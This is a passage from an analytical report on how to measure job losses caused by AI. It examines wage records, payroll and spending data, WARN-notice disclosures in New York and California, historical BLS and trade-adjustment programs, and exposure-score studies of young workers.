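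It is also worth asking of any record, including those now used to study AI, who filled it in and what they stood to gain or lose by what they wrote.

### Wage records and AI

Employers in every state report each covered employee's name, Social Security number and quarterly wages to the state unemployment insurance agency. As Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data* explains, the agency uses these wage records to decide who qualifies for benefits. The Census Bureau combines the states' files and publishes the results as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which give the number of jobs, hires and departures by industry, place, and workers' age and sex.

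Employers report how much each person earned because the benefit system depends on pay, not on what people did at work or why they left. The wage records of the insurer described earlier would show that 30 people's pay had stopped and 12 people's had started, but not that the 30 were clerks or which of them had left by choice. Clerks whose week shrank from five days to four would look the same as clerks whose hourly rate was cut by a fifth, since both would show a fifth less pay. The office that never opened and the freelance writers whose contracts lapsed would not appear.

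The records also come late. Equitable Growth reports a delay of four to six months, so researchers would not see that a job ended in January until around August or September. An indicator that also waits six months to see whether the employer refills the job would run about a year behind.

Wage records also miss some employees. Abraham and colleagues compared them with CPS answers for 1996 to 2003. About 18 percent of people who told the CPS they had a wage job of the kind that unemployment insurance covers had no earnings in the wage records for that quarter. About 6 percent of people with earnings in the records had not reported such a job to the CPS. The researchers think the people missing from the records were paid off the books or wrongly classified as contractors. Misclassifying workers saves employers payroll taxes, so this gap is not a random error.

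Even so, wage records are especially useful for studying displacement because they follow the same person from one employer to the next. Researchers can use them to see whether people who left the insurer found work within a year and how much less they earned, which layoff announcements don't show.

### Adding the occupation

Several groups want states to collect more data from employers. In *The case for enhanced wage records*, a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Evermore and Raderman (2026) note that most states do not ask employers for occupation, hours or work location, though a growing number do. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model law for states, would add each employee's occupation code, hours paid, main workplace ZIP code, and full-time, part-time or seasonal status. The institute, which is close to the Trump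 administration, wants the data mainly to evaluate education and training and to detect benefit fraud.

For an AI indicator, occupation and hours would matter most. Hours would show whether a worker's earnings fell because of a shorter week or a pay cut. If the records included occupation, the state could count the claims clerks at each insurer every quarter. A drop of 30 at one company that lasted two quarters would come close to the event defined earlier for the indicator, a job that ended and that the employer did not refill. The records would still not show why the jobs ended, so researchers would have to compare companies that had adopted AI with similar ones that had not.

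Washington State already collects employees' occupations. According to the Washington Employment Security Department's *About SOC codes*, employers have had to enter either a job title or a code from the federal Standard Occupational Classification for each employee since the first quarter of 2024. Employers who knowingly leave it out pay a penalty. A state task force on the future of work had recommended the change, and the legislature said one of its reasons was to evaluate job training.

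Employers have a reason to fill in the new field but not much reason to fill it in well. The code does not affect their tax rate, so they have no reason to lie, but they also lose nothing by giving 200 people the same vague title. Letting employers give a title instead of a code makes this worse, because someone has to work out later what an "associate II" does.

The occupation in a payroll record also depends on the instructions given to employers. Washington Employment Security Department's *SOC code reporting required*, an older page, told employers to classify a person with several duties by the one that needs the most skill or education. Under that rule, an office worker who types letters four days a week and does the accounts on the fifth counts as a bookkeeper. If software took over the letters and the worker's hours dropped to one day a week, the recorded occupation would stay the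 same, and only the hours would show the loss. If software took over the accounts instead, the records would show a change from bookkeeper to typist, even though the worker had not changed jobs.

Washington's data also start more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether clerical work was already shrinking. And employers may get better at choosing occupation codes, just as parents got better at claiming a tax credit. If companies file everyone as a general office clerk in 2024 and sort them into more exact occupations by 2026, general office clerks will seem to disappear. The state could check for this by following individual workers. Someone whose code changes while their employer, hours and pay stay the same has probably been reclassified, and the state should not count that as a lost job.

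A state that starts now would still have the series it needs in a few years. It should require both the code and the title, and publish the share of records where the two do not match.

### Private payroll data

Payroll companies such as ADP, which pay wages for other employers, record the occupation or job title that most state files lack, and they have it within weeks. The best-known study of AI and young workers, discussed in a later section, used such data.

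A payroll company's data cover only the employers that buy its services. These may be larger, newer or more concentrated in certain industries than employers in general. Researchers can correct for size and industry, but not for how readily the clients adopt new software. The client list also changes over time. If the company signs up many technology start-ups one year, the number of programmers in its data will jump, even if programmer employment elsewhere does not.

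The usual remedy is to follow only employers that were clients for the whole period, but that leaves out companies that closed. Some of them may have closed because of AI, like the tutoring company whose students switched to chatbots. A researcher could find out how much this omission matters by comparing the payroll company's figures with state wage records for the same industries and quarters. The wage records arrive later, but they cover employers whether or not they use a payroll company.

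### The contractors missing from both

Wage records and payroll files normally leave out contractors. The United States had an estimated 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, according to Equitable Growth. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* argues that companies will replace freelancers before employees because they can let a contract expire without paying severance, and because freelancers often do separate, well-defined tasks that language models do well, such as designing a logo or writing a blog post.

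*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records of its business customers' card payments and bills from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The study includes only companies that had paid an online freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent of these companies' spending, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the companies had stopped using the marketplaces by the second quarter of 2025.

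Some of this decline would have happened without AI because of how Stevens chose the companies. Suppose 100 companies each buy freelance help in half of all quarters, at random, and never change their habits. About 25 of them will have bought some in both early quarters of 2022, but only 12 or 13 of those 25 will buy any in a given later quarter, so about half will seem to have stopped. Real companies buy more regularly than this, so chance probably explains only part of the decline. The timing also suggests more than chance, because a decline caused by the selection alone should have come at once, whereas growth in marketplace spending had turned negative by the third quarter of 2024 and stayed negative.

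The study's strongest evidence is that the companies most dependent on marketplaces made the largest shift to AI. But this evidence has the same problem, since a company with unusually high freelance spending in one quarter is likely to spend less later anyway. Stevens notes that the heaviest users spent significantly more on marketplaces at the end of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their spending may have started falling before the chatbots arrived.

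Among the heaviest users, each dollar cut from marketplaces came with 3 cents of extra AI spending, which Stevens interprets as a saving of 20 to 25 times. In the next group it was 30 cents. A tenfold difference between neighboring groups suggests that neither figure is a reliable price for replacing a freelancer. If a company met a freelancer on Upwork and then hired her directly, Ramp's data would show a dollar lost to freelancers even though she lost nothing. The study also leaves out AI spending with Google and Microsoft because Ramp could not identify it separately, so the true cost of AI is higher than the data show. Stevens does not claim that AI is reducing the total number of jobs.

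The marketplaces have their own data. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, found no simple pattern of substitution. Some kinds of work that people often do with ChatGPT had gained a larger share of Upwork's job postings, and others had not. Postings for AI-related projects had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than other postings in the same field and month. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers go well together. More importantly, the comparison of tasks uses shares of postings, which would stay the same if demand for every kind of freelance work fell by half.

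The two studies may both be right, since Ramp's customers could be buying less routine freelance work while other clients post larger AI projects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found substantial losses in routine work and growing demand for more complex tasks in earlier research on online marketplaces. But these marketplaces are a small part of the labor market, and results from them are hard to generalize, according to the review. A translator who gets her work through agencies, or a photographer who works for local newspapers, may never use these marketplaces.

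The 1099 forms cover far more contractors, but the $600 reporting threshold could distort a count of losses. Suppose three agencies each paid the translator $900 last year and $500 this year because they now use machine translation for the easy jobs. Her income from them fell 44 percent, from $2,700 to $1,500. But each payment is now below $600, so none of the agencies has to file a form, and in the tax data she appears to have lost all three clients.

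An indicator for contractors should therefore measure how much businesses pay them, not only how many people they pay. The tax authorities could publish total 1099 payments by the industry of the paying business, counting only payments above a fixed limit. Because tax data take a year or more to arrive, a company like Ramp could provide a faster estimate, as long as it covers all payments to contractors and includes customers that started using contractors after 2022. Statisticians could then correct this estimate each year to match the tax total, much as BLS adjusts its monthly survey of payroll jobs once a year, mainly to unemployment insurance records.

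## Ask employers why jobs were cut

Wage records can show that a job ended but not why, and the most direct way to find out is to ask the employer. New York, Connecticut and California have decided to do so, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes employers' stated reasons every month. The answers so far are hard to reconcile. Challenger counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, but no employer ticked the automation box on New York's WARN form in the first year after the state added it in March 2025.

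### New York's empty box

An employer that ticks New York's box must also name the technology. In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices and have talked about adopting AI, as HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) notes, but none of them ticked the box.

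Employers had little guidance. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that because the legislature did not change the WARN statute itself, a company may not know whether it has to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Companies also have little reason to tick the box, since they would then have to name a product and might get calls from reporters and unions, while the state would struggle to prove that a blank box was false.

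Many layoffs are never reported on the form. According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, an employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file if it lays off 25 or more who make up at least a third of the people at one location, or 250 in total. A bank that dismisses 200 of the 2,000 people in a Manhattan tower does not have to file, and neither does the insurer that lays off 20 clerks. WARN data also leave out remote workers, as Equitable Growth points out, and much of the work that language models do well can be done from home.

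Comparing New York's zero with the 142,393 exaggerates the conflict, because most of the New York notices date from 2025, when employers blamed AI less often. Challenger counted about 1.17 million announced cuts through November of that year, and employers blamed AI for 54,694 of them, just under 5 percent. The same share of New York's 28,300 workers is about 1,300. Employers on the state's list were cutting an average of 175 jobs each, so if AI cuts were spread as evenly as other cuts, seven or eight of the 162 employers should have ticked the box. But AI cuts seem to come mostly from a few very large companies. One or two filings could have accounted for all 1,300 workers, in which case a year with none would not be surprising.

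A survey with no legal consequences gave a similar result. In August 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey how AI had affected their workforces. They report in the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that very few firms had laid anyone off because of AI and that firms were more likely to retrain people. Some had scaled back hiring, which WARN notices don't record. Fear of legal consequences therefore explains at most part of New York's count of zero.

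### Connecticut and California

Since October 2026, a Connecticut statute has required employers that file WARN notices to disclose whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, as Giella reports. It is too early for results.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires more detail. It adds to a state law that covers workplaces with 75 or more people and requires notice when an employer lays off at least 50 within 30 days, closes the site or moves it 100 miles or more. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must give extra information when AI or other technology that replaces or automates jobs caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part." The notice must include the line "This notice is for a technology displacement" and give the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, the occupations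 and locations of those jobs, the functions that the technology will take over, and the type of technology. The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly statewide summary.

This is a much better question than New York's. A reader can check occupations and job functions for plausibility, as BLS staff did with the job descriptions in 2017. The weak point is that the law does not define "substantial part." Legislators had changed the standard more than once. An early draft covered jobs lost "in whole or primarily" to AI, according to the law firm Ogletree, and the June version required that AI cause the layoffs "in whole," according to an attorney's analysis for Reuters (2026).

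To see how much the wording matters, suppose a company has 300 customer-service agents at one site. It installs a chatbot, loses its largest client and dismisses 120 agents. Losing the client would have led it to dismiss 90 of them even without the chatbot, so AI displaced 30 people.

| Rule | Standard of cause | What the company could report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's form | Technology contributed | Yes, on a notice covering 120 people |
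| Connecticut's law | Cuts connected to AI or other technology | Yes, on a notice covering 120 people |
| California's law | In whole or in substantial part | 120, 30 or none |
| California's June draft | In whole | 30 or none |

Under California's law, the company could decide that a chatbot responsible for a quarter of the cuts was not a substantial cause, and leave out the AI section. The department could narrow this range by publishing worked examples. The simplest rule would be to count the jobs the company would have kept without the technology, which is 30 here.

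The quarterly summary will also cover technology other than AI. The phrase "other automated technology" includes a warehouse robot or a self-checkout machine, although *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the rule as covering layoffs caused by an AI system. Since employers must name the type of technology, the department can separate AI from other technology, and it should do so starting with the first summary.

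An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, with penalties of up to $500 a day. The final law only calls for the department to report on the subject by January 2028 and to consider recommending such a notice. Its definition covers permanently ending "hiring or contracting" for a type of position, so a future notice could cover the insurer's freelance writers, who would not appear in any other official source.

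Employers can expect SB 951 to apply from January 2027, because the statute sets no starting date and California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. Giella gives July 2027, but July 1, 2027 is the date for a companion law on automated firing decisions, SB 947, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). The penalties have not changed, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, and SB 951 sets no separate penalty for filing a notice without the AI section.

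### How Challenger builds its count

Challenger's staff collect layoff announcements from company statements, news reports and public filings, including WARN notices. They record how many jobs the employer plans to cut and the reason it gave. They enter the whole number in the month of the announcement, even if the company will take years to carry out the plan. They have listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. The AI total therefore measures how often employers publicly blame AI, weighted by the size of the cuts.

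AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from 5 percent in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21 percent in the same months of 2026. Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, but the share also rose because all other cuts fell by half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. The 2025 total included nearly 300,000 cuts from the downsizing of the federal government. Even without those, other cuts fell by a third. The same pattern would appear if employers had begun to relabel ordinary layoffs as AI cuts, or if AI were replacing more people while the rest of the economy did well.

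The monthly figures are also uneven. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that AI returned as a reason in November 2026 after three quiet months, and that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it in their long-term plans. The apparent trend in AI job losses can therefore depend on a few announcements, and some of the jobs they cover will still exist in 2029.

### AI washing

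Executives who announce layoffs are speaking to investors, while the people who fill in WARN forms are thinking about regulators and lawsuits. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) described executives and investors as generally optimistic that AI would raise profits, but noted that employers might be reluctant to admit that it had eliminated jobs.

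In early 2024, UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. Within days, a spokesperson said that AI was not replacing workers, as Fortune (2024) reported. Any given tally of AI job losses is likely to include only one of these statements.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts as random walker, cites New York's empty box as part of the evidence that companies are AI-washing their layoffs of software engineers. If companies blame AI when doing so has no consequences but stop when a statement has legal weight, their public claims deserve less trust. The argument has some merit, but New York's sample is small, and a company may have been dishonest on the form instead of in the press release.

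Oracle's job cuts are harder to explain as AI washing. The company stated in its annual report that its use of AI has reduced its workforce and may continue to do so, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Shareholders can sue over false statements in an annual report. Oracle cut about 21,000 jobs worldwide in a year, but the statement does not specify how many of them AI replaced. Oracle also sells computing power for AI, so it benefits if people believe that AI saves labor.

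Some companies truthfully blame AI for cuts that are not displacement in the ordinary sense. A company may dismiss recruiters to help pay for data centers, even though no software has taken over the recruiting. Or it may cut staff because it expects AI to do their work next year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2025 memo that the company expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. That October, after Amazon announced 14,000 cuts, Jassy told investors that the reason was company culture and not, for the moment, AI. Amazon's blank box in New York is consistent with that explanation, but someone who had read only the memo could easily have counted the 14,000 cuts as jobs lost to AI.

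These cases suggest that both sources are wrong in predictable directions. Challenger's count probably includes many jobs that AI did not take over, and it misses AI-related cuts that employers did not announce. New York's count is almost certainly too low. Neither is a reliable upper or lower limit on the true number of jobs lost to AI.

Researchers could test for AI washing directly, because Challenger's list names companies and wage records can be used to track their workers. A year after a company blamed AI for cutting 1,000 support jobs, a state that collects data on workers' occupations could check whether the jobs were gone, whether the company had refilled them, and whether it had cut just as heavily in departments where AI is of little use. If the company had refilled the jobs, either AI wasn't the real reason for the cuts or the plan to replace the workers with AI had failed.

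### When BLS asked about every large layoff

For most of the period from the 1980s to 2013, BLS ran a program called Mass Layoff Statistics that did much of what the states are now attempting. State agencies searched unemployment claims for employers whose former workers had filed at least 50 new claims within five weeks. Staff then telephoned each employer to ask whether the layoff would last more than 30 days, how many people had lost their jobs, and why. They matched the employer's explanation to a list of about two dozen reasons, which included automation or technological advances.

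In a typical year, employers gave automation as the reason for well under 1 percent of the job losses. They usually cited the end of a season or a contract, or weak demand, even though machines were taking over much factory and clerical work in those years. A factory that buys robots may let its workforce shrink through retirements and close the old production line only when orders fall. The employer can then truthfully say that weak demand caused the layoff that month, but the robots are the reason the jobs don't come back.

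BLS found a better approach in 2004, during a public argument about companies moving jobs abroad. It still asked employers the reason for a layoff, but it also began to ask whether they were moving work from the site to another location or another firm, and whether the new location or firm was outside the United States. In the first quarter of that year, employers reported about 4,600 job losses that involved moving work abroad, roughly 2 percent of the 239,000 job losses in the large layoffs the program covered.

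That figure was surely too low for offshoring as a whole. It left out layoffs at small employers and could not include work that companies started abroad without closing anything at home. But the question was about something the employer had done, so an honest manager could answer it without guessing what would have happened otherwise. The equivalent question for AI is whether software now does work that the dismissed people did, which is close to the question proposed earlier for workers.

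BLS stopped the program in 1992 for lack of funds, revived it a few years later and ended it for good in 2013, when automatic budget cuts forced the agency to save about $30 million in a few months. When ChatGPT appeared, the United States had gone nine years without an official count of layoffs by cause.

Reviving the Mass Layoff Statistics program would be more useful than adding checkboxes to WARN forms. The program would identify layoffs from unemployment claims, so it would count employers even if they failed to file a notice. BLS could ask every employer in the same words, and federal law protects the confidentiality of the answers, so neither investors nor opposing lawyers would see them. The program would still miss small layoffs, unfilled vacancies and contractors.

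### When investigators decided the cause

Another federal program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, investigated the causes of job losses itself instead of relying on employers' explanations. It gave benefits to people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers, unions, employers or state officials could petition the Department of Labor, whose investigators collected the company's sales and production figures and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. Because workers had to be certified to get benefits, the program also produced a count of jobs lost to trade.

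The count depended heavily on the legal standard. Under the original 1962 law, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the major reason for rising imports and that those imports were the major reason for their job losses. The government approved no petition until 1969. In 1974, Congress required only that imports had "contributed importantly," which it defined as a cause "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause." Approvals then rose sharply.

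In 1980 two agencies applied different standards to the same industry. The Department of Labor certified large numbers of auto workers as harmed by imports. That November, the International Trade Commission could recommend protecting American carmakers only if it found that imports were a "substantial cause" of the industry's troubles, meaning a cause at least as important as any other. It voted three to two that they were not, because the recession had done more damage. Trade law is no guide to how courts will read California's statute, but if they gave "substantial part" the same meaning, the company in the table would report no AI layoffs.

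Although the investigators applied a fixed standard and the department assigned cases more or less at random, the economist Benjamin Hyman found that some approved noticeably more petitions than others. The program also counted only people who applied, and it excluded most service workers until 2009. Its authority to certify new groups lapsed in July 2022, when Congress did not renew it.

Investigating every layoff that might involve AI would be slow and expensive, but an agency could investigate a random sample of, say, 200 a year, looking at what the company bought, who does the work now and what happened to its sales. The results would show how far employers' own answers could be trusted, and the agency could use them to correct the cheaper count based on those answers.

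### The turnover survey

Goldschlag proposes adding a count of AI-caused hires and separations to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly BLS survey of employers, but only if testing shows that employers can answer it. Goldschlag expects the count to be useful only in the short run. The survey would also ask whether the firm uses AI.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants the government to give JOLTS low priority and to add occupation and hours to state wage records instead. But its objections are to a proposal from a group of senators, who wrote to the agencies in spring 2026, to have JOLTS collect the occupations and wages of people who are hired or leave. The foundation argues that this would burden businesses and lower the response rate, and that the 7,000 to 8,000 businesses that complete the survey each month are too few for such detail. It does not discuss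 simply asking employers how many layoffs were due to AI, which wage records could never show. Goldschlag also rejects occupation questions in JOLTS and wants occupation in the wage records.

The small sample is still a serious problem for Goldschlag's question. Challenger's AI cuts for 2026 average about 13,000 a month, while JOLTS usually finds around 1.7 million monthly layoffs and discharges. If Challenger's figure were right, AI would account for fewer than one layoff in a hundred, and the monthly estimate would swing depending on whether the sample included one of the few companies making large AI cuts. If employers also wrongly blamed AI for just 1 percent of their other layoffs, the total would more than double.

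The question is still worth adding, because it is cheap, BLS would keep the answers confidential, and they are most useful now. BLS should publish the results annually instead of monthly, and drop the question if too many employers say they don't know. It should also ask about unfilled jobs, since employers seem to be reducing hiring more than they are dismissing people.

### The Warner–Hawley bill

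Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs substantially due to AI, people hired because of it, positions left unfilled because of it and people in retraining. The department would publish the layoff totals. As introduced, the bill covers publicly traded companies and lets the department decide which private ones to add. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December.

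The bill's list of events is better than the list in any state law now in force. Under the bill, the insurer would have to report its 20 layoffs, its 12 hires and the ten posts it left empty, so a reader could work out both a gross and a net figure. The reports would still leave out the clerks' shorter weeks and the freelancers' lapsed contracts. A bill before New York's legislature would also require companies that are publicly traded or have more than 100 employees to report annually on unfilled positions.

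But the bill has the same weakness as California's standard, because "substantially due to" leaves the company to decide how much of a layoff to attribute to AI. Public companies would also write their reports with investors in mind if anyone could read them. Congress could reduce both problems by having employers report the number and occupations of dismissed workers whose work is now done by software, and by publishing only industry totals. The Department of Labor could then send investigators to a sample of the companies that reported no such workers.

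## Estimate the effect without asking anyone the cause

Employers may not know how many of their jobs AI has eliminated, and some would rather not say, so most economists who study the question infer the answer from a comparison instead of asking. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, they rank occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them, then check whether those near the top have fared differently from the rest. They work with occupations and industries because the available statistics sort workers that way.

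The ranking depends on an AI exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use it to do. If the number of clerks falls after AI tools spread and the number of roofers does not, the difference between the two changes is an estimate of AI's effect. The estimate is good only if nothing else affected clerks and roofers differently in the same years, and most arguments about these studies are about whether that is true.

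### Scoring an occupation

The Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. For the most widely used score, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated each task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that speedup would also require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' ratings.

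Suppose a claims clerk has four tasks that take equal time: drafting letters (1), looking up policies in the insurer's system (0.5), entering claims in a database (0.5) and meeting claimants in person (0). The clerk's score is the average, 0.5. This does not mean half of all clerks will lose their jobs, because an insurer whose clerks work faster might employ fewer of them or might handle more claims with the same number.

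AI companies can also see what people use their products for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a score of "observed exposure" in March 2026. It starts from Eloundou's ratings and counts a task only if Anthropic's records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with the model gets half. If people often draft claims letters with Claude but revise them as they go, and rarely use it for the other three tasks, the clerk's score drops from 0.5 to 0.125.

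The two methods give very different levels of exposure. By Eloundou's ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found Claude in use for only 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills gets the top theoretical rating, yet Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have an observed exposure of zero. An observed score is closer to what is happening in workplaces, but it depends on who uses one company's product and whether the company keeps publishing its records.

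In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined theoretical and observed measures of AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* uses three scores of what AI could do and two of observed use, from Anthropic and Microsoft. Because the five use different scales, BLS converted each to a percentile rank, then took the median of each set. For example, an occupation that ranks at 90, 80 and 40 on the theoretical scores and at 70 and 50 on the observed ones gets medians of 80 and 60. An algorithm then sorted the 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure groups.

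BLS warns that the categories do not forecast job losses or separate work AI takes over from work AI helps with. The theoretical scores are also based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. Since the categories are relative, they would not change if AI became equally better at every occupation's work. Researchers can use them to sort workers into comparison groups, but not to track how far AI has spread.

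### Comparing before and after

Suppose researchers index the employment of young workers to 100 in both exposed and less exposed occupations just before AI tools spread. Two years later, the index is 88 in the exposed occupations and 96 in the less exposed ones.

| | Start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Other occupations | 100 | 96 | −4 |
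| Estimated effect of AI | | | −8 |
| Relative decline expected from the earlier trend | | | −4 |
| Effect that remains | | | −4 |

The researchers use the other occupations to estimate what would have happened without AI. Those occupations fell by 4 points, so the researchers attribute only the remaining 8 points of the exposed group's fall to AI. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

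But suppose the exposed group had already been losing 2 points a year relative to the others before AI arrived. Two more years of that trend would account for 4 of the 8 points, leaving an estimated effect of −4. Subtracting the trend is right only if it would have continued without AI. If it was a temporary correction that had already ended, the better estimate is still −8.

People who move between the groups cause a different error. Suppose both groups would have fallen to 92 without AI, but AI led four people to take jobs in the other occupations instead of the exposed ones. The groups would again end at 88 and 96, giving the same estimate of −8, although AI had not reduced total employment.

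### Little change across the whole workforce

The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by Eloundou's score. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

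Studies using the CPS also find little change overall. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag (2025) examined several labor market outcomes for the Economic Innovation Group, using five exposure scores from four research papers, and got similar findings with each score. Chandar, one of the payroll study's three economists, describes Eckhardt and Goldschlag's results and those of three other CPS studies as showing at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs in his review *AI and Labor Markets* (2025).

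The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, asked whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of all workers while nurses rise from 5 to 7 percent, the mix has shifted by 2 percentage points. According to Anthropic's paper, the Budget Lab reasons that any important restructuring of the economy by AI would appear as such a shift, and so far the shifts have been unremarkable. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that a Budget Lab analysis also found no evidence of an effect on employment or wages.

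Tracking the mix doesn't require an exposure score, but it can easily miss a change confined to a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. If employers cut a tenth of the jobs this age group holds in exposed occupations, the mix for the whole workforce would shift by only about half a point.

Anthropic looked at unemployment because it considered wanting a job and not finding one the clearest sign of harm. Its economists used the CPS to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. Unemployment among the exposed workers had risen slightly relative to the others since late 2022, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

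Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. A quarter of the American workforce is about 40 million people, so one point is 400,000. Challenger counted about a third that many job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Even if all those cuts had fallen on the most exposed workers, and none of them had found another job, the comparison might not have detected the losses. It rules out a white-collar depression, but not losses on the scale employers have announced.

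### A gap among the young

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much larger difference among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

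Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and then 16 percent, using data to September 2025. Both figures came from a statistical model that compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that a bad year for one company could not distort the result. After the economists improved their data processing, the model's results became more sensitive to choices about the sample. They still point toward a decline among young workers but vary in precision. The headline figure is now the simple ratio, which was 15 percent in July 2025. The gap therefore widened by 4 points in eleven months. Comparing the old 13 percent headline with the new one would wrongly give 6 points.

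The gap came from differences in hiring, not from dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both kinds of occupation, and the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest. A difference in hiring would not show up in WARN notices or in laid-off workers' answers to a survey question.

The decline was also concentrated in exposed jobs where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude rather than work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's usage records to separate the two groups of occupations. A standard increase in automated use came with about 10 percent lower employment for workers aged 22 to 25, and the link weakened steadily with age. Collaborative use had no such link. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would produce that pattern.

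Anthropic found a smaller sign of the same thing in the CPS, which interviews the same people for several months. About 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate has held steady. Since ChatGPT appeared, the rate at which they start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level. The drop is barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no such drop. Some of the people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to school.

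Orr, Tucker and Warren's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) measures AI exposure by college major instead of occupation. It scores each major by the average exposure of the jobs its recent graduates held before AI tools spread, so the score doesn't change when later graduates avoid exposed work. It then uses graduates' employment and earnings records to estimate how each major's outcomes changed after late 2022. The Census Bureau published the paper in September 2026. According to its summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates of the most exposed majors, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

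An employment indicator would count a graduate who becomes a barista instead of a junior analyst as employed, although she has lost much of the income she expected. In the payroll data, base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and other occupations, but the records for an occupation cover only the people hired into it, so similar pay trends are compatible with losses like hers.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not seem to explain the weak job market for young graduates. Slightly more of them work in jobs that don't require a degree than did three years ago, but fewer than in 2017.

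### How much of the 19 percent is lost work

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups of workers, not a count of missing jobs. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample in November 2022, 57 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, for a total of 98.

If the exposed occupations would have grown by 10 percent without AI, as the others did, they would now have 63 of these workers instead of 51, a loss of 12 jobs. But some young people may have taken less exposed jobs because they could not get exposed ones. In the extreme case, both groups of occupations would have shrunk by 2 percent without AI, and AI merely moved about five workers from the exposed group to the other. Payroll data alone can't show which case is closer to the truth. Those five workers could still be worse off if their new jobs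 pay less.

The ADP sample may also not represent the whole country, because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed. In the Census survey it fell by 2.2 points, with a margin of error from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise.

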